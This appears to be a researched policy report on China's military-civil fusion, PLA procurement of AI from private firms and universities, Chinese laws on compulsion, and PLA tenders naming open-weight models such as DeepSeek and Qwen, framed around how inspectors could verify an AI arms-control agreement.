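# China's military-civil fusion and the problem of telling civilian AI from military AI

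## China's military-civil fusion policy and the difficulty it creates

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*, also translated as civil-military fusion) is the Chinese state policy of joining the country's civilian and defence sectors so that industry, research, money and skilled people serve both. The main intended customer is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Under fusion, a private software company can bid for army contracts, and a civilian university can share a laboratory with a naval academy. Neither practice is unique to China. The American military also buys from commercial firms, and Chinese planners have studied how it does so. The Chinese version stands out for its political weight, because Xi Jinping, the country's leader, has made fusion a national strategy and heads the commission that oversees it.

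The policy makes it hard for inspectors to tell civilian AI from military AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to leave ordinary commercial AI alone but restrict military systems and any "strategic project", meaning a state-run or state-directed effort to build AI for decisive national advantage. Both governments would want verification, meaning checks that give each confidence that the other is keeping to the rules. Inspectors would have to determine which Chinese laboratories were doing civilian work, even though the Chinese government encourages the same laboratories to do both civilian and military work.

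### From defence conversion to fusion

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the term. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, traces it to 1956, when Mao Zedong told the cabinet that arms factories should be able to make civilian goods in peacetime. Little came of this. In 1964, fear of American and Soviet attack led Mao to launch the Third Front, a programme that put some 2,000 factories, many of them for defence, in China's mountainous interior over the next fifteen years.

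Deng Xiaoping turned the effort towards the civilian economy. His 1978 strategy of civil-military integration encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By the end of the 1990s, civilian products made up more than 80 percent of the defence sector's annual output. The conversion also left China with many companies that had both military and civilian roots. In 1979 the army's Engineering Corps moved 20,000 troops to Shenzhen, the new economic zone beside Hong Kong. Ren Zhengfei, who came with the corps, later founded the telecommunications company Huawei, and American officials have held his military past against the firm.

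The 1991 Gulf War led China to look to civilian industry for military technology. After seeing American precision weapons and networked command defeat Iraq, PLA strategists concluded that they needed technology their own arms industry could not supply. Chinese researchers have estimated that the equipment used in that war drew on more than 1,000 categories of industrial technology, compared with roughly 160 in the Second World War. By the 2000s, China's civilian firms were also more innovative than its defence industry. In 2005, a cabinet document allowed non-state companies to compete for defence research and manufacturing contracts, and in 2007 Hu Jintao, then the country's leader, introduced the term military-civil fusion at the Communist Party's congress.

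Xi gave military-civil fusion a higher priority. In 2015 he told PLA delegates that the country was moving from initial to deep integration, and in March 2016 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, approved an opinion on joining economic and defence construction. Kot dates the national strategy from that approval, while Singh (2026), in *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, dates it from 2015. The party set up a central commission for fusion in January 2017 and wrote the strategy into its constitution that October. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a commission of the US Congress that the leadership had never published the full strategy outline of 2018, and that proposals for a fusion law, made in 2012 and 2018, appeared to have stalled.

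Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. Since the late 2010s they have spoken instead of an "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear and judge that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. The current five-year plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, supports that judgement. Chapter 56, which covers the subject, does not use the words "military-civil fusion", but it promises joint military and civilian planning, shared resources, common standards and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements. It also calls for "mutual reinforcement between new quality productive forces and new-type combat capabilities". "New quality productive forces" is the party's term for high-technology industry. The plan adds a "green channel" to speed frontier civilian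 technology into the armed forces. *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026) found no such channel in the two earlier plans issued under Xi. Anyone who searched Chinese documents only for the old phrase would wrongly conclude that the policy had lapsed.

### How civilian work reaches the armed forces

Procurement is the most visible channel. In January 2015 the PLA opened a website for its equipment notices, so that companies outside the traditional defence industry could learn what the military wanted to buy. Winning the work is harder, because many projects require a licence. Around 1,000 private companies held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, according to figures Kania collected, and about 2,300 held a similar equipment permit in 2018. Applications were slow and expensive, and the authorities have since cut the number of certificates from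 four to three.

Companies also have financial reasons to take part. Registered military suppliers receive government subsidies and gain standing with other customers, and a firm that performs well on a public contract may get access to others that the PLA awards privately, by invitation. Local governments and ministries have also set up investment funds for fusion. One launched in 2016 reportedly began with 30.2 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion), although the amounts officials announce in this field do not always match the amounts they invest.

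Research partnerships are another channel. In 2016 the PLA's Naval Engineering University founded a laboratory for undersea optical networks with two cable manufacturers and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, agreed on joint projects with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. In Tianjin the city government set up a fusion centre specifically for AI. Fusion also extends to technical standards. Plans from 2018 and 2019 aimed to remove conflicts between military and civilian specifications, so that a component made for one market would fit the other. This makes military supply easier, but it also means that inspectors can learn less about the customer by looking at the part.

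Fewer firms take part than this activity may suggest. Chinese experts estimated that in 2019 only 2 percent of the country's private high-technology enterprises did defence work, mostly in supporting roles. Kania thought the share had probably grown since, and added that a few capable suppliers can matter more than many marginal ones. AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 support that caution. Tang sees the new green channel as a sign of trouble, because a working system would not need exceptional measures. Kania thinks the party could force companies to hand over their technology, but that coercion is unlikely to work as a general method. She finds that policy has relied mostly on incentives. On these estimates, most Chinese AI firms probably do no military work, but outsiders have difficulty identifying those that do.

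### What there is to see in an AI project

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer predicts the next fragment of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across a very large body of writing. One such computation is called a training run, and developers often follow it with shorter runs that adapt the model to a particular task. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, during which the weights stay fixed.

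Both stages use compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Engineers often measure it as the total number of arithmetic operations, so proposed AI rules sometimes set a compute threshold above which a run would count as large. The biggest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months and need a great deal of electricity, so they are difficult to hide entirely. Afterwards, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. Anyone can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, run it on private machines and train it further without the developer knowing.

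Chips perform the same kinds of multiplication whether the data are novels or radar returns, and a model that can summarise legal files can also summarise intelligence reports. Kot draws on a scheme by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, for finding where a military purpose might show. A model's data, algorithms and compute reveal little because most of them are general-purpose. A strong model's capabilities also reveal little because it moves easily between tasks. The model's specific use and deployment setting reveal much more, but in most cases these come after training.

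### Telling uses apart without giving away secrets

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, which has long made it hard to limit, and AI is an extreme case. Governments have agreed on limits for warships and long-range missiles but have failed to do so for other technologies. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute part of the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical features, how separately the two versions are developed, where and how they are deployed, and how quickly a civilian item can be converted into a weapon. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and the armed forces, which depends on its range of uses and its cost.

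Arms control is easier to verify when military and civilian technology can be told apart, as the history of Soviet missiles shows. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched space rockets and tested its long-range missiles with the same boosters from similar above-ground pads. American negotiators who wanted a freeze on missiles in 1964 therefore asked to inspect both military and space facilities. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, far from the sites where ever larger space rockets took off. Satellites could tell the two apart, and the negotiators of the first strategic arms agreements no longer demanded inspections.

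A biological fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow under controlled conditions, can produce either a vaccine ingredient or an agent for a weapon. Photographs of the building or the tank are not enough to tell which. An inspector has to learn what is growing inside, when the tank was last cleaned out and what is in the records, and in doing so also learns a good deal about how the company makes its legitimate products.

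That last point is the centre of the theory. The access that would reveal a violation also reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, and the more integrated the technology, the more of them there are. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to make sure that it builds no armed drones will see how the firm makes its power systems, which a foreign competitor would like to know. They will also see how many military drones the plant could turn out in a war, and where to aim in order to stop it. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk. In 1967 West German officials did worry that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but a reactor reveals very little about an army's tanks or aircraft, and the intrusive system went ahead. The combinations produce four situations:

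| | Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements, at first without inspections | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: limits that each side checked through its own intelligence | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from the 1970s: almost no agreements |

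Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a dead zone. One example is anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit between 1978 and 1989. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so a ban needed close inspection. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed in inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. Only one of the five periods in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

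They expect AI to fall into the same category. They argue that the features that make an AI system military will be deep in its code, and that governments will refuse to open code on which many other military and commercial systems rely. This forecast is reasonable but weaker than their historical cases. They studied only five periods and graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. AI was also not one of their 24 technologies, because they counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components or enabling tools.

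The missile example also suggests that military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to recognise over time. Soviet missiles became easier to recognise because Soviet planners, for their own reasons, put them in silos. A state's choices about how to build and deploy a technology can have either effect.

### When the suspicion attaches to a country

Kot's thesis is about this second possibility. Technology alone cannot explain why American officials worry so much less about Taiwan, which dominates advanced chip manufacturing, than about China. Observers also judge the organisation that holds the technology by its defence contracts, its owners and its executives' careers. If they meet enough ambiguous organisations, they stop judging each one separately and start to distrust the country.

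In Kot's account, civilian AI becomes harder to tell from military AI the more a country integrates its civilian and defence industries and the more it subordinates private business to the state. Integration gives civilian technology a ready route to the military, and a company that cannot refuse the government cannot credibly promise to stay civilian. China has moved in this direction on both counts. Besides fusion itself, Kot cites research on state-backed venture funds, which have invested 912 billion dollars, 23 percent of it in AI-related firms. The government has also disciplined prominent entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, the founder of the technology group Alibaba. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, went further, saying, "In China, there's really no distinction between private companies and the state."

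From the 1990s, American export controls allowed sales of sensitive technology to civilian users in China but not to military ones. This worked as long as officials believed they could tell the two apart. As that belief weakened, they blacklisted more companies, but found that a new firm under another name could replace a blacklisted one. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

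The thesis itself contains evidence, though, that ambiguity cannot be the whole cause. In the 1980s the United States sold military equipment directly to China because both governments feared the Soviet Union, and American officials cared little whether computers reached the Chinese military. Scholars whom Kot cites also find that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese, yet American allies do not treat every Californian software company as part of the US military. Ambiguity seems to cause problems when two states already expect to be adversaries. Kot studied only one country and asks readers to treat the argument with caution. The argument also describes how American officials perceive China, not how many Chinese firms actually serve the PLA.

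### Three places to draw a line

A rule that permits civilian AI and forbids or limits military AI has to distinguish the two by organisation, activity or later use.

One way to separate civilian AI from military AI is by the organisation that does the work. Existing American restrictions mostly take this form. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and the Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies that it judges to be Chinese military companies. These lists are easy to apply because checking a name requires no access to anybody's computers. But fusion makes it harder to classify organisations as civilian or military. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate with its roots in defence, behaved so much like a commercial company that before American sanctions in 2020 it had joint ventures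 or supply arrangements with IBM, HP and Cisco. In 2005 one of its institutes formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor, which reportedly made military-grade field switches as well as civilian equipment. A list that did catch every military supplier would also restrict a great deal of civilian work, because a firm that sells the PLA a logistics program may spend nearly all its time on online shops.

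A line drawn by activity depends on what is trained, regardless of who trains it. The parties might limit the size of training runs, or ban training on certain kinds of data, such as sonar recordings of submarines. Fusion matters much less here, because an army institute and a game studio would face the same rule. Size is easier to check than purpose. Anyone who saw the training data could tell that a model trained only on missile telemetry was military, but they could not tell this about a general language model, even if the PLA had ordered it. Vaynman and Volpe also expect governments to refuse this kind of access to their data.

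A rule could separate civilian from military AI by how people use the finished model. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took a similar approach, banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was the easiest part to observe, but not their production. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone. Such rules can expose a violation only after it happens, and a violation involving AI may go undetected even then, because a staff officer who reads a machine-written summary leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look at what customers ask it to do, but once it has published the weights, neither the company nor an inspector in its offices can see who is using them.

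## How much civilian firms and universities supply the Chinese military

Outsiders can count some of the PLA's AI suppliers because it publishes many of its smaller contracts. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024, each naming the winner of an AI-related contract. The buyer was the PLA in most of them and a state-owned arms company in the rest. The researchers know of no larger public collection.

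### How CSET built its count

The team used Chinese search terms, such as "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm", to find notices that might concern AI. A program then searched each project title for a broader set of words, and a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared the notice with the team's definition of AI work. The team accepted the result when both checks agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. The language model also extracted the winner, the price and the rival bids, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

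The definition is broad. It covers software that learns or supports decisions, hardware that may carry or run such software, and the collection or labelling of data, but not medical systems. The words that could mark a title as AI-related include "server", "data" and "simulation". A company in the count may therefore have sold the PLA a flight simulator or a batch of drones without training a model. The average price was also far below the cost of a large training run. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each.

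The PLA's AI-related purchases appear to be growing. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so this comparison covers only May to December of each year. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices in that period of 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, a rise of about 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent, which does not match its own counts). Their disclosed value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

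### Who won the contracts

The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues read the website and business registration of each of the 439 repeat winners. When a subsidiary named its parent, they credited its contracts to the parent, which reduced the number of repeat winners to 338. They counted companies that reported state ownership as state-owned, and all other companies as nontraditional vendors. They put universities and research institutes in a separate group.

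Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Yet 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutes with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. China Electronics Technology Group, the state conglomerate that once had joint ventures with American companies, won 90. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities with deep roots in the arms industry, won 33. Only one nontraditional vendor reached 20. The state's lead is larger still when measured in money:

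| | Repeat winners | Disclosed value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State-owned enterprises** | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| **Nontraditional vendors** | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| **Research institutions** | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won about a quarter of the $387.1 million that these notices disclose. That share is rough because about a fifth of the companies' contracts and more than a third of the research institutions' had no published price. The table also leaves out some 1,200 organisations that each won a single contract, most of which the researchers did not classify. Three-quarters of the suppliers with two to nine contracts were nontraditional vendors, so the organisations with one contract probably include many more of them, and a full count might well raise their share.

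Private firms also seem to compete on fairly equal terms for work of this size. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. Each notice lists at most the three best bids, so the true success rates are lower. State conglomerates still face little competition for major weapons, although there are exceptions. Sichuan Tengden, which opened in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. The drone has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

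iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts. Its work for the PLA included a speech processing and translation system and decision-support software. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice recognition company that took part in state surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet and that Washington put on the Entity List in 2019. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but its executives are the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), a press account of the CSET study, calls the supplier simply iFlytek. That may accurately describe who is in control, but a list based on company names would need a separate entry for each firm.

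Civilian universities supply the PLA as well. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, an internationally known centre of AI research, won 15 contracts. One, published in November 2023, was for research on how to control a neural network that makes decisions. The university also has research agreements with state-owned aircraft and warship makers, and in 2022 its president praised its work on military-civil fusion. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong after a US House of Representatives committee cited the Chinese university's defence ties in September 2024.

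Other universities on the PLA's supplier list had attracted little suspicion. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their defence links pose. Of the 51 universities with two or more contracts, 29 were rated high or very high risk, 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were not in its tracker. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts. One was for software that helps unmanned vehicles build a labelled map of their surroundings. Defense One interpreted this as a way for ships to navigate without satellite signals and thought it of limited value to commercial vessels. McFaul and colleagues linked it to advanced robotics in general, and the contract's title could describe software for a warehouse robot or a drone boat.

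### What the notices leave out

The collection contains no classified contracts, so the PLA almost certainly buys more AI than the collection shows. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. The notices may also omit the most important private suppliers, because when a successful vendor moves on to invitation-only work, that work is not public.

The count of private suppliers also depends on what companies disclose. Sichuan Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and the regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the company. It still counts as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership. McFaul and colleagues think many of the 243 vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The label therefore doesn't reliably show that a company is independent of the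 state, but it does show that the PLA buys from well beyond its traditional suppliers.

It is unclear whether fusion policy caused this. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was pushing the policy. But China's whole technology sector was growing fast in those years, so the military would have had more young firms to buy software from even without the policy. McFaul and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

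CSET found that American sanctions do not cover the vast majority of the vendors and research institutions in its study. Defense One concluded that China was tricking foreign consumers into supporting its military, but the lack of sanctions is not evidence of intent, and many of the vendors advertise their dual-use products on their own websites.

### What the PLA asked for

Besides the award notices that identify its suppliers, the PLA issues requests for proposals, which show what it hoped to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, which CSET had identified by the same method, and concentrated on command, communications, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

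Some requests had an obvious military purpose. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by their sound, a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and a library of faces and voices for making fake videos. Others could have come from a shipping company or a health ministry, such as those for forecasts of fog and tides or a tool to spot early signs of an epidemic. A few were for Chinese language models or American-designed chips, and none was for a major weapons system.

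The researchers had particular trouble classifying the requests about the sea. Software that tracks migrating fish does much the same job as software that tracks undersea vehicles, so they found it difficult, if not impossible, to tell research or safety uses from military ones. They assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. An inspector who found the same software in a company's office, with no record of the buyer, could not make that assumption.

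Most requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of trials and prototypes. They also think the PLA described sensitive projects in such detail partly to attract firms outside the traditional defence industry. But many requests were open only to companies with at least three years in business.

The researchers do not know whether the PLA adopted any of the resulting systems or how well they worked. Their examples are also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the team cites none of them individually due to their sensitivity. Outsiders can follow Chinese military AI through public documents only if the PLA keeps publishing them and someone saves copies.

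### What Chinese law requires

As far as the record shows, all of these suppliers chose to bid. American officials have often described the relationship as compulsory. Mike Pence, then vice-president, said that companies in China were legally required to share their technology with the military, and Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said the same to a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020. The investor Peter Thiel attributed the duty to an amendment to China's constitution. If they were right, there would be little point in counting contracts, because every Chinese laboratory would already be working for the PLA.

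Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Thiel seemed to have in mind the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members. Its 2017 revision mentions fusion once, in a list of seven strategies. Kania and Laskai found no statute that obliges companies to take part. Chinese experts regard the lack of one as an obstacle, and Kania and Laskai take the slow work on a fusion law as a sign that officials think their existing powers are not enough.

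Broader security laws do impose duties on everyone. Article 9 of the 1997 National Defence Law provides for rewards for people who contribute to defence and legal action against anyone who unlawfully "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Under Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law, citizens, companies and other organisations have a duty to safeguard national security. Kania and Laskai accept that an official could stretch either provision to cover a demand for technology, although neither provision mentions such a demand. They also point out that these duties had done little to bring private firms into defence work.

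Critics most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which deals specifically with intelligence work. Article 7 begins: "Any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". They must do so in accordance with the law and keep secret what they learn of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support" from organisations and citizens. Article 5 includes the armed forces' own intelligence bodies among these agencies, so the PLA can use these powers too. Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, if the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution. A 2018 amendment left these provisions unchanged.

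The law also limits intelligence agencies, which must respect the lawful rights of organisations, stay within their powers, not leak trade secrets, and accept complaints about abuse. But it gives a company no procedure for contesting a request before complying, and it does not define "necessary support". In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". A demand for a speech model to transcribe intercepted calls would probably count as support for intelligence work, but a demand for help with a torpedo's guidance system would be much harder to justify under this law. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, treats much of the law as a written form of existing practice, so its passage in 2017 may have changed less than its critics suppose.

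The National People's Congress approved a revised defence mobilisation law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), its 82 articles cover military research and the requisition and expropriation of civilian resources, with compensation. The 2010 version provided for requisition but not expropriation. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites a briefing from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which interprets the addition of expropriation as broadening the state's power over civilian firms and their assets. People who refuse or deliberately delay orders could face penalties and fines, according to Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*.

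The law imposes its heaviest duties on firms only after a national decision to mobilise. Article 9 of the April draft, available as NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), requires organisations and citizens to complete preparations in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state has ordered mobilisation. The peacetime duties could still matter for AI, because Article 7 provides for a system of data services to meet mobilisation needs. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, the technology provisions would make civilian digital infrastructure a foundation for military operations. The grounds for mobilising have also widened beyond threats to sovereignty and territory, as the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case* (2026)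 notes. An AI company that is wholly civilian today could therefore receive military orders in a crisis over Taiwan, even if it had told an inspector the year before that it did no military work.

### Evidence of compulsion and of refusal

There is little public evidence of the state forcing a firm to help. Emily Weinstein's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, published by CSET, quotes a former senior CIA official on the technology company Tencent. The official said that Tencent does not take its general direction from the Ministry of State Security, but that Chinese firms help the security services whenever those services need it. This claim comes from one unnamed former officer of a rival service, includes no specific case, and concerns the security services rather than the PLA. The American government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that Chinese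 laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence work, but it was interpreting the laws, not reporting that this had happened.

Some Chinese companies have resisted government requests for data. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then handed it over on paper, which made it harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring programme. Kania and Laskai also cite research on Chinese corporate governance which found that even state-owned companies do not always follow party orders, and that their compliance is often symbolic when they do. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance is whether the chief executive or board has political connections.

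These cases show that a large company can delay a civilian regulator that wants commercially valuable data, but not that it could refuse the PLA or an intelligence agency on a matter of national security. Kania and Laskai do not take them as proof that the companies are really independent. Writing in January 2021, they noted that the party was already tightening its hold through party committees inside technology companies and loans that depended on serving party goals.

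### Why more firms do not volunteer

Kania and Laskai called fusion "primarily aspirational" because many barriers still kept private firms out. Licensing was slow, and companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not hold the necessary licences, which excluded many leading technology companies. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity firm, moved its stock listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty. State conglomerates defended their monopolies, and commercial work usually paid better. Visible military ties were also a liability for companies with customers abroad.

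Large companies have nonetheless done some military work. Baidu, the search and AI company, set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group that reportedly studied AI for command and control. Huawei has worked on 5G with a PLA university. But the overall share of private high-technology companies doing defence work was small. Chinese experts estimated it at 2 percent for 2019, up from under 1 percent in 2010. The CSET count is consistent with those estimates, because 243 regular suppliers would be a tiny part of the Chinese technology sector. It suggests that the firms willing to do military work now win a good number of contracts.

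The way the PLA buys technology supports Kania and Laskai's view. It publishes thousands of detailed requests, accepts competing bids and pays for the results, which it would have little reason to do if it could simply order any company to hand over its technology. It could still compel companies in an emergency, or when it especially wanted something.

The Chinese state may be able to compel companies to hand over AI more easily than most technology. Kania and Laskai doubt that coercion can work as a general method, because a military system can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, but they allow that it could obtain a particular invention. A trained model is much closer to a particular invention, because it is a file that a company can copy in full the day an officer asks. The PLA would still need chips to run the model and engineers to adapt it, so it has a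 reason to keep willing suppliers. But if an intelligence agency made the request, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law would oblige the company to keep it secret, so an inspector could not rely on the company's denial that it had received one.

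## DeepSeek and the military use of freely available models

The PLA does not need to demand a model that its developer has already published. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 for reasoning models that it said matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Most Chinese AI laboratories, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. American officials have since accused the company of helping the Chinese military, and PLA purchasing notices have repeatedly named its models.

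Reports often fail to distinguish three situations. DeepSeek might work for the PLA itself, for example by training a model to order or by sending engineers to keep one running. A contractor might win a PLA tender and install DeepSeek's public model on the army's servers. Or a PLA unit might download the weights and set up the model without outside help. The army could end up with the same software in each case, but only the first would reveal anything about DeepSeek's own choices, because the company might not know about the other two.

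### The allegation of direct work

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official alleged direct work by the company, saying that its support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a copy of the Reuters story. More specifically, the official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and that procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry referred to the company more than 150 times.

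If the official's claim about services is true, DeepSeek has worked directly with the military. The 150 references do not establish this, because a notice that asks for a system built on DeepSeek mentions the company even if it has no part in the project. Reuters could not verify the number of references. The official spoke anonymously, and Reuters did not report an institution, contract or date for the services.

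A State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation in October 2025, in nearly the same words and again without details. The spokesperson was answering questions for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), a Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post also published. The accusation may still be true, since Washington may have intelligence that it cannot release, but outsiders cannot check it.

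In June, DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions about user data and chips, and in October it did not reply to a request for comment on military uses. Neither story includes a confirmation or a denial from the company.

The public evidence is slightly more specific for Zhipu, a Beijing developer that is on the Entity List. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported, in a joint report on Chinese models, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), they inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu were in regular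 contact, but they did not report what was said. The visitors might have ordered a special model or listened to a sales talk. Even so, repeated visits are evidence about the company's own behaviour, unlike a mention in a tender.

### What PLA units have asked for

Most of the public evidence consists of notices in which a PLA unit asks for a system that uses a particular model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several, and the House committees added others. Besides DeepSeek, the notices name Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax.

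| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | GLM | A model for a military office network, open to local adaptation | IANS |
| **March 2025** | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| **May 2025** | DeepSeek, Qwen | Chips on which a PLA laboratory could use both for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
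| **August 2025** | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| **January 2026** | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| **May 2026** | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Tools to write software and build AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| **July 2026** | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
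| **July 2026** | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

A cyber range is a closed set of computers on which staff practise attack and defence. Both cyber-range notices list "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements, so they may belong to one project that the PLA advertised twice. Adding up different researchers' findings could mean counting such a project more than once. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, and another for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

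These documents record what units hoped to buy. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The notices show that interest has broadened beyond DeepSeek. Baptista and Potkin saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, while three of the four 2026 notices in the table name both.

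The developer does not need to take part in fulfilling any of the requests. A model on a network without internet access cannot send data back to the company that made it, which is presumably one reason a military buyer would want it there.

### Contractors and downloads

Private contractors do much of the installation of DeepSeek's models for the PLA. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on these models. That is few compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform posts every day. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware and software firm from a coal-mining region, which runs AI mainly on Huawei's processors and has clearance for classified projects.

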